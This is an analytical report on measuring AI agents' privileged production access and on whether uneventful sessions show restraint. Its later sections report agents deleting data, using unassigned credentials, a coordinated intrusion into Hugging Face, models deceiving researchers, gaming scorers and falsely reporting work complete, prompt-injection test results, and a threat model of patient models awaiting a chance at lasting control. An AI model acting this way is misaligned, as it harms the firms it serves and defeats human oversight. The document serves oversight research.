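When an agent decides something needs repair, it hands the work to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have reviewed and that has its own limited write permissions. The system recorded 1,474 playbook runs. An inventory of the agents' own permissions would show no write access to the core platform, but an agent's reachable access includes the playbooks it can start, just as it includes a pipeline. That access is far narrower than an administrator's login, because a playbook performs only the steps written into it.

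## How could privileged access be counted across organisations?

A firm that counts its own agents' access can decide what each term means and inspect every system, but a researcher who wants a total for thousands of firms cannot do either. One firm may call any script that uses a language model an agent, while another uses the word only for software that plans its own work. Cloud providers also divide permissions differently. AWS has thousands of separate actions, Azure SRE Agent has two permission levels, and a Railway token covers an account, a workspace or a project.

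An agent can also act across several providers. If a coding agent changes code on GitHub and a pipeline there alters a database at AWS, both companies might count the agent, or neither might. If one provider finds privileged agents at 300 of its customers and another finds them at 200, the total number of firms could be anywhere from 300 to 500 unless the two providers compare customer names.

Firms have good reasons to stay anonymous in such a comparison. A list of which agents can delete which databases would help an attacker pick a target and could worry customers and insurers.

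### A minimum common record

The simplest unit that works across firms is one identity that an agent can use on one system at a stated time. Six fields would describe it:

| Field | Allowed values | Can cloud providers' answers be compared? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent type | Coding; operations; app-building; other | No. A provider sees an identity and often can't tell that an agent is using it |
| Environment | Production; a test system that can reach production; other | No. "Production" is the customer's own label |
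| Class of action | Change or delete data; alter infrastructure; deploy code; change permissions | Yes, if each provider publishes how its actions map to the four classes |
| Reversibility | Staff can undo it; only the provider can; nobody can; not checked | Partly. A provider knows about its own snapshots but not the customer's copies |
| Duration | Standing; issued for each task | Yes, if an agent that can renew a short login at will counts as having standing access |
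| Approval | A person approves every change; some changes; none | Only if the provider withholds the credential until someone approves |

Providers could compare the class of action and the duration fairly well, but neither field shows whether an agent is involved. The agent's vendor usually knows that, but only the firm knows which systems its customers depend on, so no single party could fill in the whole record.

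A 2024 European Union regulation offers a model for the layout of the common record. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, using 15 templates with fixed columns. Each cell takes one value, so a firm adds a row for each additional value. In the common record, a login that can perform all four classes of action would fill four rows, so analysts would have to count distinct identities instead of rows.

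The EU register also ranks suppliers by their distance from the firm. A direct supplier has rank 1 and its subcontractor has rank 2. The same ranking would suit agents' indirect access. A credential the agent holds would have rank 1, and a pipeline or role it can reach through that credential would have rank 2.

Some of the register's columns require a judgement, such as whether losing a service would have a low, medium or high impact. Firms must write down what they mean by each rating. This exposes differences between firms but doesn't remove them, so the reversibility field above records who could undo an action rather than how bad it would be.

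The agent-type field is the hardest to fill in because the firm may not know that an agent is using an identity. Fisher and Galluzzo, who work on identity at NIST, write in *Back to the Future* that agents running locally under a user's account make it hard to maintain a central register of agents. They want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. If firms did this, counting would mostly mean adding up their totals.

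NIST is at an early stage of helping organisations identify, authorise and audit their agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project in February, and NIST (2026) asked the public how organisations use agents and how they should carry out these tasks. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November the project was still soliciting comments and had not yet released a draft project description, according to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project aims to produce practical guidance, and NIST isn't counting agents' permissions. The responses can't be treated as a survey either, because they came from whoever chose to write.

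### Five ways to collect it

| Method | Coverage | Likely bias | Cost | Confidentiality | Who could start it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-sample business survey | Firms of every size and industry | Too low, because respondents don't know about all the access | Minutes per firm, or hours if respondents check | Strong if a statistics agency runs it | A statistics agency or research institute |
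| Totals from cloud providers | All of one provider's customers | Too low, because agents with a person's login look like the person | Low, since the logs exist | Good for totals; small groups could identify a customer | Any provider |
| Disclosures by agent vendors | Users who share usage data | Leaves out firms that switch reporting off | Low for activity, higher for permissions | Weak if the vendor has to see customers' permissions | Any vendor |
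| Audits or regulatory registers | Firms that a regulator supervises | Supervised firms aren't typical, and unofficial agents may stay hidden | Highest, perhaps days per firm | The regulator sees names and can publish totals | A regulator or legislature |
| Mandatory incident reports | Failures serious enough to report | Leaves out all uneventful access | Low overall, since few firms file | The regulator sees names | A legislature |

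### A business survey

The US Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) is a large existing survey that could include a question about privileged access. Its questions cover trading conditions and AI, including whether a business used AI in any of 15 functions, whether AI took over employees' tasks, and whether employees used generative AI for work such as coding. "Virtual agents" appear only in a list of examples, and no question covers what an agent can change or whose credentials it uses. A firm whose agent can delete the customer database could therefore give the same answers as one whose programmers only ask a chatbot for advice.

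The next version of the Census Bureau's business survey won't fill the gap on privileged access. In September 2026 the Bureau proposed repeating its longer set of AI questions with minor changes and moving three of them into the regular survey, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). The three cover the use of generative AI and its effects on the total number of employees and on new employees. The Bureau is also looking at other AI topics and takes public comments on substantive revisions, so a researcher could propose a question about access.

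A survey question about agents' privileged access would first have to pass the Census Bureau's tests. Under the Bureau's *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024), staff try out draft questions on people from businesses to see whether they can answer as intended. These interviews would probably reveal that a respondent had confused an agent with a chatbot, but not that a respondent had forgotten about an access token.

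*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares this survey with two others for the Federal Reserve. The Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses each round, and in late 2025 about 20,000 replied each time. With such a low response rate, even a random sample can suffer from self-selection, and adjusting for the size and industry of the firms that reply won't fully remove it.

Estimates of AI use also depend heavily on which firms are surveyed and how they are weighted. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 17% to 20% of businesses between December 2025 and May 2026. When the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026) put a similar question to 313 Texas executives in May, two-thirds said their firms used AI. An Atlanta Fed survey of executives, cited by Allen, found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that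 had adopted AI.

Allen thinks the biggest reason for such gaps is probably that the surveys sample different firms and count different things, which matters because large firms use AI more and employ most people. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the Census answers by employment and gets 32%, so weighting seems to explain only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. The rest may come from the wording, from who answered, or from which firms replied. A survey of agents' access would have all of these problems, and its question would be harder to answer.

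The survey would also need to oversample large firms. By Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but account for 56% of employment, so a simple random sample of 400 firms would contain about four of them. The researchers should then weight the answers to correct for the oversampling, and publish the results as shares of both firms and employment.

Pressure to give a respectable answer could also bias the results. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pushed to report that their firms use AI. They probably feel pressure to under-report privileged access, because admitting to it can sound careless.

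The Bureau's questionnaire takes about 20 minutes with the AI supplement and encourages estimates, but answering well about permissions requires someone to look them up. If that took an hour, 20,000 respondents would spend 20,000 hours on it. Asking only the 18% that use AI would reduce this to 3,600 hours. The Census Bureau's *Annual Business Survey* (2026) might suit the question better, since it already covers emerging technologies and takes respondents an average of an hour and 17 minutes.

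### Totals from providers and vendors

A cloud provider could publish how many customers have an AI agent whose identity can make privileged changes, and how many had one make such a change last month. AWS could start with the marks that identify agents in its logs and its records of who calls its models, though the totals would be minimums because some agents appear in neither. The provider should count organisations rather than accounts, since one organisation may have dozens of accounts.

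Platforms have so far published figures on databases, deployments and tool calls, but not on permissions. A provider that decides alone what to publish will tend to choose numbers that make it look popular or safe. It could reduce this problem by announcing its definition before counting and letting an outsider repeat the calculation.

The maker of a coding agent knows that an agent is running and whether the user has switched off approvals, but usually doesn't know what the login in the terminal permits. To find out, its software would have to check the login's permissions with the cloud provider and send back a category such as "can change or delete data". Many customers would probably refuse to allow this. The most cautious firms are also the most likely to turn off usage reporting, so the maker's figures could overstate how broad agents' access is across all users.

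### Registers and audits

The EU's register of technology suppliers shows how far a regulator can go in making firms complete a standard record. It covers banks, insurers, trading venues, crypto-asset firms and many others. Supervisors use it to check compliance with the EU's rules on digital resilience and to decide which suppliers are critical enough for direct oversight, according to the EBA's *Implementing Technical Standards to establish the templates for the register of information*. (The EBA is the European Banking Authority.)

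The register doesn't measure agents' access. Its list of 19 types of service includes software development and three kinds of cloud service, but not AI agents. The regulation's descriptions of its 15 templates don't mention what a supplier's software may change in the firm's systems. A bank would presumably list contracts for an AI agent and an online calendar under the same heading, software as a service.

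A register of contracts would also miss access that doesn't depend on a contract. An engineer can switch an approved coding agent from a read-only login to an administrator's without changing anything the bank has signed. Firms may add further information to the register in any format, so a bank could record its agents' permissions there now, but supervisors couldn't easily add up the results because every bank could use a different format.

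Firms must state in the register when they, or someone they appointed, last audited certain important services. A supplier's certificate doesn't count as an audit, and if there has been no audit, the firm must enter 31 December 9999. A register of agents' access could usefully copy this by requiring the date on which someone last tested each identity's permissions. Supervisors could then see which identities' permissions had never been tested.

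### Incident reports

The reporting rules in the EU's AI Act will seldom cover deletions by coding agents. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to notify national authorities of serious incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A guide from Agent Liability EU lists what counts as serious: death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious damage to property or the environment.

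This duty probably wouldn't cover an agent that wipes a car rental firm's bookings, because a general coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system under the Act. If the bookings include personal data, EU data protection law may require a separate report, but that report concerns the people whose data the firm lost and may not mention an agent.

The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template when it expected the duty to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026), so authorities will probably receive few reports before then.

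Even a broad reporting duty would, like the incident catalogues, miss access that never causes an incident, but it could supply details that the catalogues lack. If each report had to include the six fields of the common record, investigators could learn whether most losses involve standing access, or how often a person had approved the command that caused the loss. The Commission wants its approach to align with a common reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, so a field added to that framework might spread to several countries' forms.

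### Correcting for wrong answers

Suppose a research institute surveys 400 firms drawn at random, and 30% say that at least one of their agents has privileged access. The usual 95% margin for sampling error is

> 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 400) ≈ 0.045

or about 4.5 percentage points. That margin assumes every answer is right. Now suppose the question catches only 60% of the firms that have such agents, because the others don't know about an inherited login or a stray key. It also wrongly flags 5% of the firms without them, perhaps because the respondent was thinking of a read-only assistant. If *p* is the true share, then

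> 0.30 = 0.60 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*)
>
> *p* = (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) ≈ 0.45

Epidemiologists use the same correction when a medical test misses some cases and raises some false alarms. In whole firms, it looks like this:

| | Said yes | Said no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a privileged agent | 109 | 73 | 182 |
| Don't | 11 | 207 | 218 |
| Total | 120 | 280 | 400 |

Wrong answers matter more here than sample size. Surveying 4,000 firms instead of 400 would shrink the margin of error to 1.4 points, but the estimate would still be 30% when the true figure was 45%.

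Dividing by 0.55 also increases the sampling error from 4.5 percentage points to about eight. The corrected share depends heavily on the two error rates. If the question caught 80% of true cases, the share would be 33%, and if it caught 50%, the share would be 56%. An institute therefore has to measure the error rates, rather than guess them, by testing the actual permissions at some of the firms.

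The checkers must include firms that said no, because all 73 hidden cases are among them. If the checkers visited only the 120 firms that said yes, they would find the 11 false alarms and lower the estimate from 30% to 27%, further from the truth. With 50 randomly chosen checks in each group, the final estimate would have a margin of roughly nine points, wider than the original 4.5 but around the right number.

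The institute should treat respondents who answer "don't know" as a third group, publish their share, and check a sample of them. Counting them as noes would hide some of the firms that most need checking. According to Allen, 10% to 11% of respondents to the Census survey didn't know whether their business used AI at all, and a question about permissions would surely get more such answers.

Error rates will also differ by type of firm. Someone at a ten-person company may know about all its agents, but a bank's security chief can't. If only 4% of small firms said yes, the formula above would give a negative share. Either the 5% false-alarm rate would be too high for small firms, or the question would be too crude to measure anything so rare. The correction also doesn't account for firms that never replied.

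### Keeping the series comparable

A change in a survey's wording can affect its results more than real change does. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether businesses used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". Among the five industries Allen examined, reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. Some of this may have been real growth, but most probably wasn't, and no single conversion factor would have worked for both industries.

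The standard remedy is to run both versions for a while. Suppose the institute gives each version to a random half of its sample in the same month, and 30% say yes to the old wording and 36% to the new. If 42% say yes to the new wording a year later, that equals about 35% under the old (42 × 30/36). The institute should calculate this ratio separately for each industry. It should also run both versions together again occasionally, because the ratio may change over time.

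Defining agents by what they do can avoid some rewording of the questions. Product names date quickly, and so do general terms. NIST's concept paper of February 2026 discusses "AI agents", but by November the NIST project page had changed this to "SI agents", for Super Intelligence. A question about software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on live systems would still apply when terms change or new products arrive. The list of examples can change each year as long as the four classes of action stay the same.

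The institute should also keep the individual records, including the underlying permissions, as well as the totals. It could then recalculate earlier years if it later decided, for example, that restarting a server no longer counts as privileged. Providers would have to keep dated versions of the tables that map their actions to the four classes, because they frequently add actions.

Firms may also get better at answering. Suppose the true share stays at 45% for two years, while better inventories raise the proportion of true cases that the question identifies from 60% to 80%. The reported share would rise from 30% to 39%, which would look like a surge in privileged agents. Only new checks each year could show that firms had discovered access that already existed. Returning to some of the same firms would also help, because researchers could ask whether an agent reported for the first time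 was new. The Census Bureau's current design allows this only briefly because it replaces the whole sample every year.

### A credible first estimate

The best way to count privileged access is to combine a random-sample survey, permission checks at some of the responding firms, and totals from at least one large cloud provider. The survey covers firms of every size, and the checks correct its errors. The provider's logs give a minimum count that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Vendor disclosures could later add detail about approval settings, and incident reports could show which kinds of access do the most damage, but neither would help much with a first estimate of how common the access is.

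A university or research institute could run a pilot without waiting for new regulation or a place in the official survey. If the pilot covered 400 firms and included 100 checks at two working days each, the checks would take 200 days, about a year of one person's work. Firms would be more willing to take part if they could run the checking program themselves and return only the six fields, with no account or resource names. The institute would have to publish how many firms refused, because those that let someone test their permissions may be more careful than the rest.

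The survey should also record which cloud providers each firm uses, so that its results can be compared with a provider's totals. Suppose the corrected survey finds that 45% of one provider's customers have a privileged agent, and the provider's logs show marked agents making privileged changes at 20% of comparable customers. The two figures are compatible, since the logs give only a minimum. If the logs showed such changes at 60% of those customers, the survey's figure would be too low, and the institute should first look for agents that its checkers had missed.

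## What can agents' conduct with production access show about their restraint?

A count of agents with privileged access would also help in judging how restrained agents are. On any working day, agents hold credentials that could delete a company's customer records or shut down its live service, and presumably most of their sessions end without either happening. Someone could take this as evidence of restraint, arguing that if agents tended to abuse power, some would have done so by now, because they get the chance many times a day.

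Agents' conduct in production can be better evidence of restraint than a laboratory test because losing a real database would do real harm, whereas a test has to imitate those stakes and the model may recognise the imitation. But an uneventful session is evidence of restraint only if the agent could have done harm and nothing else would have stopped it. Inferring restraint from production conduct therefore requires a count of such opportunities, which neither a list of incidents nor a log of actions provides.

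### Which sessions count

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team in which three developers ran coding agents with approvals switched off, on machines that held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents each deleted a temporary table on a production system. In both cases, the developer had just made the table and planned to rebuild it, and reviewers found the deletion authorised and harmless.

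No incident catalogue would include this team, and a log of destructive commands would show two events. The agents had more opportunities to cause harm than that, because every session in which one of them could have reached a production database counts, even if it only read a file. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of sampled tool calls were irreversible can't be used to count these opportunities, because it leaves out harmful actions that agents could have taken but didn't.

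Sessions in which a control would have blocked the harm should not count as evidence of an agent's restraint. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, in some runs with a gate that blocks forbidden actions. Agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs without the gate and in none with it. The paper attributes the absence of crossings in the gated runs to the gate, not to the agents. By the same reasoning, AWS DevOps Agent's record of never deleting a database is not evidence of restraint, because AWS refuses its deletion requests.

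A developer can also create opportunities for an agent to misbehave and count them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. A company that runs such a simulation knows how many sessions it ran, but it has to show that they resemble real ones.

### The rule of three

Suppose an auditor examines 10,000 comparable sessions in which an agent could have deleted production data, and finds no deliberate harm. "Deliberate" here means that the agent was trying to cause the damage, or caused it knowingly for some purpose that nobody had given it. If the true chance of such harm is *p* per session and the sessions are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants the largest *p* that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time:

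> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
>
> *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 uneventful sessions, it puts the rate below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to that ceiling. If agents had a million such sessions a day, a rate just under the ceiling would mean almost 300 deliberate harms daily. The auditor would need three million uneventful sessions to lower the ceiling to one in a million.

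Small tests provide very little evidence of restraint. Using a slightly different formula for their rebuilt incidents, Wang, Alam and colleagues calculate that no harm in 15 sessions is compatible with a harm rate of about 20%, and no harm in 30 sessions with a rate of about 11%.

The ceiling also depends on the auditor's assumptions:

| What is true of the 10,000 sessions | Highest rate compatible with no observed harm |
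|---|---|
| They are independent, and someone would notice every harm | 3 in 10,000 |
| They are independent, but people would notice only one harm in ten | 30 in 10,000 |
| Only 500 of them gave the agent an opportunity | 60 in 10,000 opportunities |
| They come from 100 firms, and all sessions at one firm turn out alike | 300 in 10,000 |

The last row is an extreme case, but complete independence is also unlikely. Copies of one model share their training, and copies at one firm often share a prompt and tools. If something in that prompt led one copy to do harm, it would probably affect the others. A new model also at least partly restarts the count, because its predecessor's record describes different software.

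A company will usually notice if an agent deletes its customer database, but it may never notice if the agent copies the database or gives itself an extra permission. In *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that repair infrastructure, a review of action logs from 515 trials produced 27 flags. One of the flagged agents had deleted live copies of a database's records. The paper cautions that the absence of a flag doesn't show that anyone reviewed every action, so the other trials weren't necessarily clean.

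The auditor also cannot rely on what agents report about their own work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Codex's command-line agent reported its task complete in 11 of 36 steps where its work failed more than half of the hidden tests.

### Mistakes, limits and intent

The known deletions, including the one at PocketOS, look like mistakes. Wang, Alam and colleagues catalogued 72 incidents with real-world harm. In 62 of them there was no attacker, and the agent was doing its assigned task when it missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists two similar cases outside production. One agent deleted a user's emails. By her account, it had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history. Another agent worked out the wrong location for a folder and erased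 the user's home directory.

An experiment supports this reading. Wang, Alam and colleagues added a warning to the output of the agents' tools, naming the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would erase the production database. The warning reduced harm for all five models they tested, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%, and most of the harm also remained when they merely restated a rule. (These rates are far above the 18% to 33% in the main experiment, presumably because the team tried the warnings where agents usually failed.)

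An agent that hadn't noticed the hazard would behave this way. An agent that wanted to destroy the data might also stop when warned, to hide its intent, but nothing else in these cases suggests that motive.

If the deletions were mistakes, they are mainly evidence about competence. A company's record of deleted databases doesn't reliably show whether its agents have hostile aims. Some cases are also evidence about whether agents respect limits, which is closer to restraint. For example, the PocketOS agent may have believed it was fixing a problem in staging, but it used a token that nobody had given it.

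*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measures how often agents exceed their authority on harmless tasks, using 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four agent products. In one scenario, a user asks for a casual tidy-up of a folder with five files, including two that are rubbish and one that is a backup of credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the backup.

The wording of a request greatly affects the results. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that removing an explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to do raised the share of Claude Code's runs with unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. Without the statement, the agent had to infer its limits from the task. An auditor who found no violations among carefully worded requests would learn little about sessions in which a developer types "clean this up". The two kinds of session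 aren't comparable, and pooling them would understate how high the violation rate can get.

### What 6,560 runs under attack measured

Agents fail much more often in tests where someone tries to mislead them. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses 328 cases built from 76 office tasks, such as compiling a staff handbook from policy files. Each case includes an instruction from a simulated attacker, placed in the user's message, a file, a web page, an add-on skill, the agent's stored memory or a tool server. The team combined four agent programs with five models and ran each of the 20 combinations once on every case, for 6,560 runs.

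The agent triggered at least one predefined unsafe signal, such as a protected value appearing in the finished document, in 4,461 runs (68.0%). It did so in 568 of the 720 runs in which the attacker wanted something destroyed or corrupted.

Every case behind the 68% contained an attack, which most ordinary sessions presumably don't, so the figure is not a production incident rate. The tests used invented data and excluded production credentials and live targets. For some harms, a run counted as unsafe even if the environment blocked the forbidden action the agent attempted. The result is good evidence that planted instructions often work on these agents but, as with the rebuilt incidents, the incident rate in ordinary work also depends on how often agents meet the hazard.

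For the argument from uneventful use, the safe runs matter more. There were 1,971 of them, but they don't all show restraint:

| Safe runs | Number | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recognised the risk and took a protective step | 356 | Explicit defence |
| The agent met the planted instruction, but there is no evidence of defence | 1,072 | No unsafe signal, for unknown reasons |
| No confirmation that the agent met the instruction | 543 | Possibly no opportunity |

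Only 18% of the 1,971 safe runs contained explicit evidence that the agent had defended itself. In the rest, the agent may have ignored the instruction, failed to understand it or never opened the file. Counting every safe run as restraint would therefore overstate the evidence more than fivefold. Some agents, however, may have recognised a risk without leaving any evidence that they had.

Agents in the benchmark completed the user's task in 4,344 of the 4,461 unsafe runs, so a user who checked only the finished work would often have missed the misconduct. When Zhou and colleagues calculate their margins of error, they treat cases built from the same task as related, and an auditor would have to treat sessions from the same firm the same way.

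### Frontier models that exceeded their scope in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model designed to work unattended for long periods had got around restrictions during internal use, and had once published work outside the company despite being told to post it only internally. OpenAI paused access, retrained the model, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

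In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described how OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 700 agents took part, and the investigators wrote that the agents "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope", according to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026).

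In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model acted beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, Hale (2026) expects the release to be delayed rather than cancelled.

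The Australian government also opened an investigation in September, after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt that case offline. Agents based on five current models used a login saved in the browser to enter the restricted part of the portal in 14 of 15 sessions. They entered it in none of the 30 sessions without the hazard. Like a coding agent in a logged-in terminal, these agents used access that nobody had assigned to them.

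These cases reflect worse on the agents than the deletions do, because in at least some of them the agent went past a limit it had information about. They still don't show that agents want to do damage. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents trying to trick an evaluation's scoring program into accepting cheats. OpenAI attributes this partly to impossible tasks in the evaluation, along with the models' persistence and messages from other agents.

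If agents mostly break limits when they can't finish a task within them, thousands of uneventful sessions on tasks they could finish are weak evidence of restraint. A company would learn more from sessions in which the agent lacked a permission it needed, as PocketOS's agent did when its credential didn't match, so an auditor should count those sessions separately.

The intrusion also shows why sessions can't always be counted as independent. If 700 agents join one attack after exchanging messages, their sessions are closer to one event than to 700. But the agents didn't all behave alike. The online discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes an agent that declined to take part and called the activity malicious. Hundreds of others didn't join, but that doesn't necessarily mean they refused.

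OpenAI's July post makes a version of the argument from uneventful use, saying the company hasn't observed any serious circumvention of safeguards in the weeks since it restored access to the long-running model. The post doesn't give the number of sessions, which determines how strong this evidence is. By the rule of three, 300 uneventful sessions would put the rate below 1%, and 30,000 would put it below 0.01%. The result is also partly due to the new monitor, which can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases with the monitor running, the monitor still missed some misaligned actions, all of which the company judged to be of low severity.

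### A database and a decisive opportunity

Much of the worry about AI systems' restraint concerns a rarer situation, in which an agent or a group of agents could gain control that people would be unable to take back. Access to a company's database differs from such an opportunity in almost every respect that would matter to an agent with bad aims:

| | Ordinary production access | An opportunity to seize lasting control |
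|---|---|---|
| Reach | One company's data or cloud account | Many organisations, including those able to shut the agents down |
| Reversibility | Often recoverable from a backup or the provider's copy | Not reversible by people |
| Chance of detection | High for a deletion, lower for copied data or a new permission | Low until it is too late to respond |
| Gain to the agent | Nothing lasting from a deletion | Large for many long-term aims |
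| Need for coordination | None; one request can be enough | Probably many agents over a long period |

Deleting a database would be a poor move for an agent that wanted power. The agent would gain nothing lasting, and the owner would probably notice within hours and would likely withdraw its access. An agent with bad aims and some foresight would therefore leave the database alone, as a harmless agent would.

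Suppose, for example, that we think a model is 90% likely to be harmless, 5% likely to be impulsive and do deliberate harm in one session in 1,000, and 5% likely to be patient and behave well until it could win lasting control. We then observe 10,000 independent, uneventful sessions with ordinary production access.

| Invented type of model | Probability before | Chance of a clean record | Probability after |
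|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | 100% | 94.7% |
| Impulsive | 5% | 0.005% | Under 0.001% |
| Patient | 5% | 100% | 5.3% |

The clean record nearly rules out the impulsive model. But the harmless model is still 18 times as likely as the patient one, and the patient model's probability rises slightly because the impulsive model has become much less likely. More sessions of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish the harmless model from the patient one.

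One reply is that some opportunities are better than others, and a patient model would have to judge every one correctly, in many copies at once and on long tasks, while making the ordinary errors that agents make. Suppose it misjudged one session in 10,000 and revealed its aims. A clean record over 10,000 sessions would then lower a 5% probability that the model is a patient one to about 2%, and a clean record over 100,000 would lower it to almost zero. How much we can learn from uneventful use therefore depends on how often a patient model would slip, and on whether investigators would recognise the slip or mistake it for an ordinary error.

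Some production access also comes closer to a decisive opportunity than a database login does. An agent that can change permissions could give itself access that outlasts its task, which would be harder to spot than a missing database. An agent that controls logging could hide what it did. Restraint in those sessions is better evidence than restraint in sessions where the agent could only delete records. It would be mildly reassuring about larger stakes if violations became no more common as the possible gain increased, but an increase would be a serious warning even if nobody had lost any data.

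This trend may not hold if the stakes change abruptly. A capable system might tell a modest opportunity from a decisive one and behave well whenever the opportunity is modest. No amount of data on modest opportunities would then show how it handles a decisive one. According to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR's pilot assessment of four AI companies in those months found that their agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run outside their developers' control. It also found that the agents couldn't make these deployments highly robust against active attempts to shut them down. If that is right, those agents had no decisive opportunities to decline, so there are no relevant sessions to count and the rule of three sets no upper limit on how often agents would misuse one.

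Investigators can also study agents that have already broken a limit. METR wants them to ask whether an agent would have gone further under different circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They could rerun the episode with more for the agent to gain or less chance of it being detected, and compare what it does. They would still have to establish that the model couldn't tell the rerun from real use.
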